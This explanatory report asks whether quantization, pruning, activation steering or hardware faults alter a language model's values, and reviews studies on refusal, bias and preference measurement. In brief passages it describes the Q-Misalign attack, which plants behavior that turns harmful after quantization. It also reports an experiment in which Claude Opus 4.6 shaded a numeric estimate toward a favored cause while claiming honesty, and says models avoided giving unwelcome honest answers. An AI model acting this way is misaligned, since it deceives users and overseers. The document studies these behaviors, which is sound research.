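# Can Quantization, Pruning, Steering or Hardware Faults Change an AI System's Values?

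## What can change a language model's behavior after training has ended?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word should come next. It gets its abilities from training, which sets billions of numbers inside the program. Developers normally leave those numbers alone after training ends, but the numbers, or the calculations that use them, can still be changed. Engineers round the numbers to save memory, or delete some of them. Researchers add their own numbers to the model's internal states while it runs. Chips also occasionally make errors that alter the stored numbers or the calculations.

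Quantization, pruning, steering and hardware faults can each make a model worse at its work. It is less obvious whether they can also change what the model is disposed to do, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or which side it takes on a political question. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond to a kind of situation in a certain way. A value is a disposition, consistent across situations and wordings, to favor some outcomes over others.

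### From text to a choice of words

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as many small processing units, loosely modeled on neurons and arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Weights are stored numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input into output, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next.

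After its last layer, the model has a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The program then either takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero there should be no randomness. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

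### Where dispositions come from

In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts that text better. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. A later stage teaches the model to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and keep a steady character. The developer rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, adjusting the weights slightly each time. Most of the literature calls this stage post-training, but "alignment training" is less confusing here because "post-training quantization" means something quite different. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mainly sharpens the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, though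 they are unsure how complete that account is.

A controlled experiment shows that alignment training can directly set a model's preferences. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, with one group's answers making up from 0% to 100% of the examples, and trained three pretrained models on them. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the training sets. On other questions, they leaned the same way but less strongly. The models' general ability did not vary systematically with the mix of opinions. Training can therefore change a model's preferences without a systematic change in its ability, and changes made after training may also affect one without the other.

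Such traits also show up in a model's activations. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared the activations of three models as they played different characters, and found that the characters differed most in how much they resembled the Assistant. Consultants and analysts resembled it closely, while ghosts and hermits were at the opposite end of the range. If a trait corresponds to a direction in the activations, a person or an accident might strengthen or weaken it without any training.

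### Four kinds of change

Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that each can be stored in fewer bits. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes a typical case in which 16-bit numbers become 8-bit integers, so the model needs far less memory but may lose some accuracy.

Pruning sets weights to zero, or deletes neurons or whole layers, to make a model smaller. The aim is usually to remove the parts that affect the output least.

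Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers that specifies a direction) to its activations during a run. The weights don't change, and the steering lasts only as long as the operator keeps adding the vector.

Hardware faults corrupt a model's numbers by accident. A soft error, for example, is a temporary fault that flips one or more stored or computed bits. Engineers call it silent data corruption when the machine returns a wrong result without warning.

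| Change | How long it lasts | Deliberate? | Aimed at a behavior? | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | As long as the copy is in use | Yes | Usually not | Weights, sometimes activations |
| Pruning | As long as the copy is in use | Yes | Usually not | Weights |
| Activation steering | While the vector is added | Yes | Yes | Activations |
| Hardware fault | One calculation, or until someone reloads the weights | Usually not | Usually not | Either |

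In this report, the "reference model" is the original as its developer trained and tested it, and an "altered copy" is the same model after any of these changes. The table includes the word "usually" because there are some exceptions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies a form of quantization that rounds the activations a model keeps from earlier words and leaves the weights unchanged. *Jagged Robustness* mentions an attack named Q-Misalign, in which an attacker prepares a model to behave well at full precision and turn harmful once an unsuspecting user quantizes it.

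Quantization, pruning, steering and hardware faults are "non-learning" changes, meaning that they don't adjust the model to fit a reward or new examples of good behavior. Alignment training compares a model's answers with some standard, such as a reward or an example of a good reply, and adjusts the weights so that later answers come closer to it. Rounding a weight or accidentally flipping a bit involves no such comparison.

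The line between training and these later changes is not perfectly clear. Many compression methods first run sample text through the model to find out which weights matter most. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested four such methods, each using 128 passages of 512 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The text influences the result, but the methods use it to keep the compressed model close to the reference model, not to teach it new behavior. Steering is harder to classify. In one method that Liu and colleagues used, the steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on one group's answers and on the other's. Those answers are in effect examples of the wanted behavior, although they don't change any weights. *Q-realign* (2026) comes closer still to training, by adding an objective to quantization that pushes the activations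 for harmful requests away from those for harmless ones. This is a small amount of alignment training, so the results are poor evidence about what rounding does by itself.

### The decision margin

A small disturbance is more likely to change a choice that was close. The decision margin is the gap between the model's scores for its top two options. With only two options and a margin of *m*, the higher-scoring option has probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*m*).

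If the margin is 0.1, the model picks the first option 52.5% of the time. A disturbance of 0.2 against that option changes the margin to −0.1 and lowers the share to 47.5%. If the margin is 3, the same disturbance reduces it to 2.8, and the share falls only from 95.3% to 94.3%. The contrast is larger under greedy decoding, because a model that always picks the option with the top score would change its answer every time in the first case and never in the second.

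Much the same rule applies to a whole vocabulary. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that the highest-scoring word stays on top as long as its lead over each other word is larger than the amount that word gains on it, whatever causes the change. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) extends an analysis of bit errors in simpler networks to rounding in language models. As expected, the quantized models differed most from their originals at the words where the originals were least certain, with a correlation of 0.92.

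A flip is a test item on which the altered copy answers differently from the reference model. Most flips seem to come from close calls, though a wide margin doesn't rule them out. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers, in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. Between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical size of the rounding noise. This pattern was weaker for language models acting as judges. For one judge, a prediction based on simple bell-shaped noise put flips at 23.6% of comparisons, but the actual rate was 37.6%, and some flips occurred at margins that should have been safe.

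Ordinary tests also do not measure a model's margins, meaning how far its chosen answer is ahead of the alternatives. *HiFA4* (2026) looked only at questions that a model answered correctly both before and after 4-bit quantization, and found that the direct form of the rounding had still narrowed the margins. Liu and colleagues found that steering revealed a similar hidden difference among models that ended up with a Republican lean. Models that had leaned Republican since their first stage of training switched sides on 6% of questions under steering, while those that had started out neutral switched on 16%, even though their final preferences fell in the same range.

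None of this shows which way the flips go. If they go both ways equally, the altered copy is less predictable but no more inclined to one side. Felicio measured the direction of the disturbance at close calls in 372 altered copies and found that it narrowed the margin about as often as it widened it, as noise would (the median share was 50.4%). But the texts were mostly mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and encyclopedia prose, and an alteration that favors neither direction on those could still push one way on requests for help with a crime.

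### One word at a time

Each word a model chooses becomes part of the input for the next, so a single changed word can redirect everything after it. This can happen even when the model itself is unaltered. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The run produced 80 different texts in total. The differences came from rounding, because a server adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, and this slightly changes the rounded sums. When the engineers kept the order constant, all thousand answers matched.

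*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the point at which two runs of another model diverged. In one run, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a difference of about 0.12 in log-probability. In the other, the two probabilities were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other, and the model chose "have". Changes in hardware and workload alone shifted one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 9%.

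A change in wording does not always change the answer, though. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, and between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. When one of the models wrote computer programs, the two formats gave identical text only 26.2% of the time, but in 97.6% of cases both versions passed or both failed. On mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's final answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changed words therefore overstates how much the answers change, by an amount that depends on the task.

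The beginning of the answer matters most for refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Once about a fifth of the reasoning was written, the decision to refuse or comply rarely changed. Ri and colleagues could also predict the outcome fairly well from the model's activations at the very first word, although the word itself was almost no help. The tendency to refuse was largely in place before the model had written anything, so one unlucky word near the start may not be enough to undo a refusal. An alteration that changes those early activations is probably a greater threat to a refusal than one that only swaps near-synonyms.

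### Tested in one form, run in another

These changes matter in practice because people often run models in a different form from the one developers tested. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) points out that developers currently do alignment training on the full-precision model without accounting for later compression. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found a fivefold rise in quantization. They also describe a new layer of intermediaries who quantize and repackage other developers' models. Two of the ten most downloaded models of the year to August 2025 were 4-bit copies.

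Someone who rents access to a model may not know which version they are getting. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers for a single DeepSeek model and noted that services under one model name can differ in quantization and in many other ways. Some suppliers to the French government's site for comparing models may also serve copies at 8 bits or lower without saying so, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

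An accuracy check may also miss a problem. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model that kept its medical knowledge best at 4 bits, losing 1.7%, also had the largest drop in refusal rate. The share of harmful requests it declined fell by 17.8%.

Behavioral audits can go wrong in the same way. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether a model asked to make a decision as of a past date uses its knowledge of what happened next. With the same weights, the effect was 19.3 percentage points in an 8-bit copy and 5.6 points at 16 bits, where the margin of error included zero. A 4-bit copy gave a result close to the 8-bit one, so an auditor could not have predicted from the number of bits which copy would differ from the others.

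## How can a change in values be told from damage to abilities?

Suppose someone asks a model how to read a neighbor's email without the neighbor knowing. The reference model refuses, but the altered copy explains how to do it. The copy's values may have changed, so that it now puts the user's wishes above the neighbor's privacy. It may instead have lost an ability and failed to recognize that the account belongs to someone else. Its control may be weaker, so that it still ranks refusing above helping but no longer acts on that ranking. Or its responses may have become more random, so that it refuses nine times out of ten and this was the tenth.

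All four produce the same entry in a table of test results, so telling them apart takes further questions.

| What changed | What to do next | What the altered copy would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Ask which outcome is better, here and in other privacy cases | Favor the user's wishes in most of them |
| An ability | Ask whose account it is | Get it wrong |
| Control | Ask whether the request is harmful | Call it harmful, but help anyway |
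| Randomness | Repeat the request many times | Sometimes refuse and sometimes help |

There is some evidence that a model's control over its behavior can weaken. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. An alteration could therefore damage the link between judging a request harmful and refusing it, while leaving the judgment intact.

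### Four tests for a changed value

A shift in behavior is more likely to be a change of values if it goes consistently in one direction, appears across topics and wordings, persists over repeated runs, and leaves abilities intact, though each of these tests can give a wrong result.

The direction of the changed answers is the easiest clue to quantify. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each offering a cautious answer and a permissive one. The reference model and the altered copy both answer every item, and their answers differ on 60, a flip rate of 6%. If 30 of these flips go from cautious to permissive and 30 go the other way, the net shift is (30 − 30)/1,000, which is zero. If 50 become permissive and 10 become cautious, the net shift is (50 − 10)/1,000, or 4%, although the flip rate is the same.

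McNemar's test checks whether a lopsided split could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 940 items where the answers agree, since they don't show a direction. If the alteration favored neither side, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is (50 − 10)²/(50 + 10), or about 26.7. The usual threshold is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only about one time in twenty. Sixty fair coin tosses would split 50 to 10 or worse, in either direction, about once in six million tries. Passing the test doesn't mean that the shift is large, since a split of 38 to 22 would also pass, with a statistic of 4.3 and a net shift of just 1.6%.

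A net shift in one direction doesn't mean that a value has changed, either. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose among four meaningless labels shown in changing order. One version of Cohere's Command model picked the label RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it stood in the list, and Grok 3 picked whatever came first in all 50. If an alteration strengthened a tendency to pick the first option, and the permissive answer usually came first, the copy would look more permissive than it is. Showing every pair of answers in both orders solves that problem. Damage to comprehension is harder to rule out, since a copy that no longer understands a request might fall back on helping, which is the right response to most requests. A real change in values can also produce no net shift, since a copy that became more permissive about drugs and more cautious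 about weapons could easily score zero.

Checking several topics and wordings guards against the quirks of a single question, but not against a general tendency, such as agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, which would affect every topic. Pairs of statements with opposite meanings can expose such a tendency. Requiring consistent results can also be too strict, because even unaltered models rank outcomes differently when the task around the question changes. A real shift may therefore appear in some settings and not in others.

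A shift that persists across runs is weaker evidence of changed values than it seems, at least after quantization or pruning. The model is altered once and carries the same errors into every run, so an arbitrary change in its answers repeats as reliably as a meaningful one. Repeated runs average out the randomness of word choice, but to find out whether a shift is an accident of one particular rounding, researchers would have to compare several copies altered in slightly different ways. Unaltered models can also be inconsistent. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two leading models to predict which emoji went with a tweet. Even at a low temperature of 0.2, more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers over five runs.

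A general ability test is best at catching the simplest alternative explanation, that the altered copy has become worse at everything. A good score does not prove that the copy understood the items on which its answers changed. A better check is to ask the copy what the user is requesting in those items and who would be affected. A drop in accuracy does not prove that values are unchanged, since an alteration can damage both abilities and values.

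### What the common tests measure

Refusal tests present harmful requests and count how many the model declines. They measure how a model responds to direct requests, but not why it responds that way. If a program scores the answers only by looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that", it counts gibberish as compliance. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so a refusal test also needs harmless requests.

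Refusal rates also miss milder forms of resistance. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition. In some versions, winning would fund a harmful cause. The researchers removed outright refusals, then had AI judges that didn't know about the cause compare the remaining texts with ones written with no cause attached. The judges preferred the texts written for a harmful cause only 40.5% of the time. A model can apparently comply and still do worse work, so a copy that refuses less often may still have some of its disposition against harm.

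Stereotype tests, such as the widely used BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), include questions that can't be answered from the story provided. For example, a story might mention an old and a young job applicant, and the test then asks which of them struggled with the computer test. If the story doesn't say, the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A second version of the story supplies the answer, to check reading comprehension. When the story doesn't say, a copy that is only guessing should name the young applicant about as often as the old one. Mostly naming the old one suggests a stereotype, though a copy that has trouble following the story might also fall back on common associations between words. Quantization has often been tested this way, and the next section covers the results.

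Political questionnaires ask for opinions directly. The Political Compass Test asks the model to rate 62 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An unpublished formula turns the ratings into an economic and a social score, each between −10 and +10. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave the test to four small open models with ten prompts. Temperature and similar settings made little difference, but the wording of the prompt strongly affected the economic scores. They then trained the models further on eight sets of text, some political and some neutral. The scores often changed significantly, about as often after neutral text as after political text. For the Mistral model, all eight sets changed both scores. Kamal and colleagues point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical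 formulas. If neutral text can change a model's score, a different score in an altered copy is poor evidence that its politics have changed.

A questionnaire also can't detect a bias that the model never states. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to matched requests about opposing subjects. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. The researchers scored each model separately on even-handed tone and on helpfulness. A model that hedges about everything scores well on tone but badly on helpfulness. An altered copy that had become vague through damage might therefore seem balanced if researchers scored only its tone.

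How much a model's own position shows also depends on the kind of request. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) covers six models and 220 contested questions. When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own positions. When a user facing the decision asked for advice, all six moved toward their own positions, but by very different amounts. An alteration could presumably change one of these behaviors without changing the other.

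### Turning choices into scores

The most detailed method is to make the model choose between two outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any preference for a position.

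Researchers then look for a set of scores that fits the choices. One common scale is Elo, which comes from chess. If A has the rating *a* and B has the rating *b*, the formula is:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 600 gives 97%. This is the same formula as for the decision margin, with one unit of margin equal to about 174 Elo points. Chess ratings change after each game, but researchers studying AI models can fit all the choices at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same mathematical form, and convert the result to Elo points. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 models choosing which questions to answer. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was usually more than 600 points.

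Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so comparing two copies of a model requires a fixed reference point. For example, *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences* sets the rating for opting out at zero. Later work on steering uses such scores to test whether an added vector has changed a model's preferences.

Randomness can look like a weaker preference on this scale. Suppose the reference model has a 600-point gap between two options, and an alteration turns a quarter of its choices into coin tosses. The favorite's share of choices falls from 97% to 85%, and the gap shrinks to about 300 points. The preference seems to have halved, although it is unchanged in the other three quarters of the choices. A change in how the model ranks the options is therefore better evidence of a changed value than a general shrinking of the gaps.

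Some methods try to separate preferences from errors. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each outcome varies around an average from one question to the next, and estimated both the average and the spread. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates preferences and errors together, using answers to direct questions, and compares its predictions with what language models did in the last round of several games. Predictions and behavior differed most consistently in how much money the model itself earned, so even after allowing for errors, answers to questions are not a safe guide to other behavior.

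### Do language models have values at all?

All of this assumes that the reference model has values that could change, and researchers disagree about that. Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that models do have values. They tested 23 models for cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. They concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", including some values that no developer would want, such as valuing human lives more in some countries than in others.

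Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, replied that the forced choice had helped to create that last result. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4o would openly rank people by nationality, but a weaker one to the method, because a forced choice can reveal a slight lean that a neutral option hides. Slight leans matter in a study of altered copies because they mean narrow decision margins.

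Khan and colleagues also changed the format of survey questions, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. This often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Some tests are more sensitive to such changes than others. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording a standard values questionnaire made the scores vary by 9.3% on average, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%, so some of the instability seems to come from the questionnaires rather than the models.

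A harder test for the believers is whether a model's preferences stay consistent in new cases. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list, wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, only 59.5% of the series were consistent, meaning that improving the outcome never made it less popular. The best model reached 80.1%. The models did understand which versions were better, since they picked the better of two 97.3% of the time when shown both side by side.

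That standard is strict, because one small dip in a series of seven counts as a failure. The models' choices still tended to follow the quality of the options, and in about 95% of the sets this tendency helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models had real leanings, but their finer rankings were unreliable. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about life and species, so the failures don't look like plain noise.

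Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, reached a similar result by changing the task. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. A model writing a school essay may be guessing what such an essay would argue, and the study can't separate that from a change in what the model itself prefers. Because preference scores depend on the setting as well as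 the model, a fair comparison between a reference model and an altered copy has to keep the setting the same.

These preferences may influence some of a model's behavior but have little effect on how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman found rankings that were as orderly as those in *Utility Engineering* and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then told the models that good work would bring about an outcome the models had ranked either high or low. The judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply telling the models how important it was to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. Zhou and Ackerman report that an earlier paper, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that preferences predicted advice about donations and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects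 on task performance.

Other experiments show that models' preferences can affect their behavior even when nobody asks for those preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its figure in steps to 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest best guess. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient, which seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models had to carry out the task they chose, and they avoided questions whose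 honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

Zhang and colleagues, who tested 106 models, argue that models have values because a model's answers vary from run to run but stay close to a stable center. About half of the 21 models they examined in detail gave answers that varied less than those of the population of any country in their human survey data. Part of their argument is weak, because a model that keeps predicting the same wrong emoji has a habit, which need not be a value. The narrow range of answers to questions about values is better evidence. However, they attribute it to alignment training that makes models stable and controllable, and a skeptic could accept all their measurements and still regard the consistency as a trained style of answering.

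The broad order of preferences, such as saving lives over receiving money, seems to be coherent, while close rankings and exact rates of exchange depend heavily on how and where someone asks. A reversal of the broad order in an altered copy would therefore be hard to dismiss as noise, although a swap between two neighboring outcomes would mean very little.

### If models have only dispositions

Several researchers avoid the deeper dispute by claiming less. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models feel anything. Betley and colleagues reserve "values" for preferences that reflect general principles, but don't assume that a model follows them in every context. This standard is looser than the one psychologists apply to people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that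 the evidence on models challenges a core assumption of theories of human values, that values are stable across situations.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, a family of philosophical views on which having a desire largely consists in having the right dispositions. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold a related view, that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational in light of them. On either view, a skeptic who grants that a model has the whole pattern of dispositions can't then say that it has "only" dispositions and no desires. The skeptic has to argue that the pattern is too patchy, which experiments can test.

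Testing whether an altered copy's values have changed means comparing its choices with the reference model's to find the situations in which they differ and how wide a range those situations cover. A shift limited to one wording or one task is a change of disposition, and it becomes a change of value only as it spreads across many wordings or tasks.

Many dispositionalists hold that you can't specify what a belief disposes someone to do without also mentioning their desires, or what a desire disposes them to do without mentioning their beliefs. This complicates testing damaged models for changes in values. Suppose the reference model recommends giving money to charity A, and the altered copy recommends charity B. The altered copy may care about different things, or it may have forgotten that B is a fraud. We can't tell which from the choice alone, so a test of values has to include questions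 about what the altered copy believes about the options.

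## Does storing the weights at lower precision change what a model chooses?

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits changes some of its answers but seldom shifts them consistently in one direction. At 4 bits, the answers sometimes shift in one direction, and in small models the shift can be large. The shift can make one copy more willing to help with harmful requests and another less willing, and the main studies have not found a value that quantization reliably strengthens or weakens.

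### How rounding works

A quantization program splits the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale of evenly spaced marks. A simple 4-bit scale has seven marks on each side of zero, and the largest weight in the group sets the step between them. If that weight is 0.8, the step is 0.8/7, or about 0.114. A weight of 0.30 lies 2.6 steps from zero, so the program stores it as 3, and the model later uses three steps, or 0.343, in its place. An 8-bit scale has 127 marks on each side, so the step is about 0.006 and the same weight becomes 0.302.

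One unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight is 4.0 instead of 0.8, the 4-bit step widens to 0.57. The weight of 0.30 then rounds to 0.57, nearly double its value, and every weight closer to zero than about 0.29 rounds to zero.

| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits, with an outlier of 4.0 in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.571 |
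| 0.30 | 0.302 | 0.343 | 0.267 | 0.571 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.45 | −0.447 | −0.457 | −0.533 | −0.571 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the step between representable values, so the last few removed matter most. Smaller groups limit the harm from outliers, but each group needs its own scale, which takes extra storage. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the "4-bit" copies that Kaya (2026) made took 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

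Each number a layer outputs is a sum of thousands of weights, each multiplied by an activation, so rounding errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The remaining error is the same on every run and can change the model's choice when two options are nearly tied.

### What the formats do differently

Round-to-nearest, the method in the example above, rounds each weight separately. GPTQ works through a layer and adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the rounding errors so far. Suppose two weights of 0.30 always multiply equal activations, so that only their sum of 0.60 matters. Round-to-nearest turns both into 0.343, for a sum of 0.686. GPTQ would round the first up to 0.343, lower the second to 0.257, and then round that to 0.229. The sum is then 0.571, and the error is a third as large.

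AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) runs sample text through the model to find the weights that multiply the largest activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the activations down to match, so the rounding distorts them less. GPTQ also needs sample text, so both methods preserve what matters for processing that text, and the text may have nothing to do with refusing requests.

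GGUF is a file format used with llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. It can store weights rounded by different methods. In variant names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, the number after the "Q" is the approximate number of bits per weight, and some variants mix several precisions. Two copies of a model both labeled "4-bit" can therefore have quite different rounding errors.

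### Stereotypes

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran the broadest study of quantization and social bias, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized ten models, with between half a billion and 14 billion weights, in five ways each and compared the 50 copies with their originals on 13 sets of questions. On some sets, up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed about the same.

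Quantization mostly changed answers about which the original model had been uncertain. When the model had been very uncertain, 10% to 20% of its answers changed, compared with fewer than 2% on most question sets when it had been confident. On a set of questions about social stigma, the models were almost certain that the right response was "can't tell", and fewer than 1% of answers changed. Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more answers then changed. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that uncertainty makes answers easier to change, although the extra training may have had other effects too.

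The overall bias scores changed significantly in 11.4% of comparisons, after a correction for the large number of tests. Scores were as likely to fall as to rise, and the changes centered on zero. Round-to-nearest at 8 bits changed about 2% of the scores, while the 4-bit methods changed between 9% and 13%. Larger models' scores were no more stable than those of smaller models.

The 21% figure comes from a test in which models write free text and another model, Llama Guard 3, labels it safe or unsafe. A graduate student checked Llama Guard's labels on three similar tests and found that only 64% of the reported changes were real. On BBQ, where models choose from fixed answers and no judge model is needed, 13% to 14% of answers flipped.

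Hua and colleagues also warn that a steady average can hide harm to particular groups. In one copy, biased answers about men rose by 18.6%, and in another, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%. These are the most extreme results from 50 copies and many groups, so random flips alone would probably have produced some large changes. Averaged over all the models, the changes were +1.6% for men and −1.1% for short people. The warning still applies to anyone using one of the extreme copies.

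### Do compressed models fall back on stereotypes?

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini at five precisions, from 16 bits down to 3. Each copy answered 12,148 questions from the BBQ bias benchmark five times, and the correct answer was always "unknown". Between 16 bits and 3 bits, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 0.764 to 0.631, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 0.175 to 0.242. They conclude that quantization erodes the effects of alignment training, so that the models revert to the stereotypes in their pretraining text.

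The paper's totals support only part of this. The three answer shares add up to one, so the share naming the group that the stereotype doesn't fit must have risen from 0.061 to 0.127. "Unknown" therefore lost 13.3 percentage points, of which 6.7 went to the stereotyped group and 6.6 to the other one. BBQ's usual bias score for such questions, the stereotyped share minus the non-stereotyped share, barely changed, going from 0.114 to 0.115. If the models had reverted to stereotypes, most of the new answers should have been stereotyped, since at full precision 74% of the answers that named a group were.

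Random guessing doesn't quite explain the results either. If 31% of the answers had become random picks among the three options, "unknown" would have fallen by the same amount, but the stereotyped share would have risen to only 0.224 and the bias score would have dropped to 0.079. On average, then, the 3-bit copies kept their existing bias but abstained less often. Because this is an average over three models, one of them could still have become more stereotyped.

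Rath and Maliakkal emphasize the results for individual questions. Of the questions that drew no stereotyped answers at 16 bits, between 6% and 21% drew some at 3 bits, depending on the model. But they selected these questions for their scores of zero, which could only stay the same or rise. Among questions that had nearly always drawn the stereotyped answer, the average score fell from 0.958 to 0.706. The total rose because questions that started at zero outnumbered the rest by nearly five to one.

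The paper also reports a large effect among questions that drew some stereotyped answers from the start, and treats it as amplified bias. The effect size is 0.742 in Cohen's *h*, which measures the distance between two proportions. A fall from 0.958 to 0.706 gives an *h* of 0.73, so the reported effect is almost certainly a decrease.

The paper also claims that ordinary quality checks miss these changes, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text. The abstract says perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the paper's table lists increases of 2.8% for Mistral, 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi. At 3 bits, where most of the new stereotyped answers appeared, perplexity rose by 10.2% for Mistral, 27.5% for Qwen and 83.3% for Phi. Anyone checking perplexity would have noticed that the 3-bit copy of Phi was damaged. The claim holds up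 better at 4 bits, where Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but gave stereotyped answers to 5.6% of the questions it had previously answered without them.

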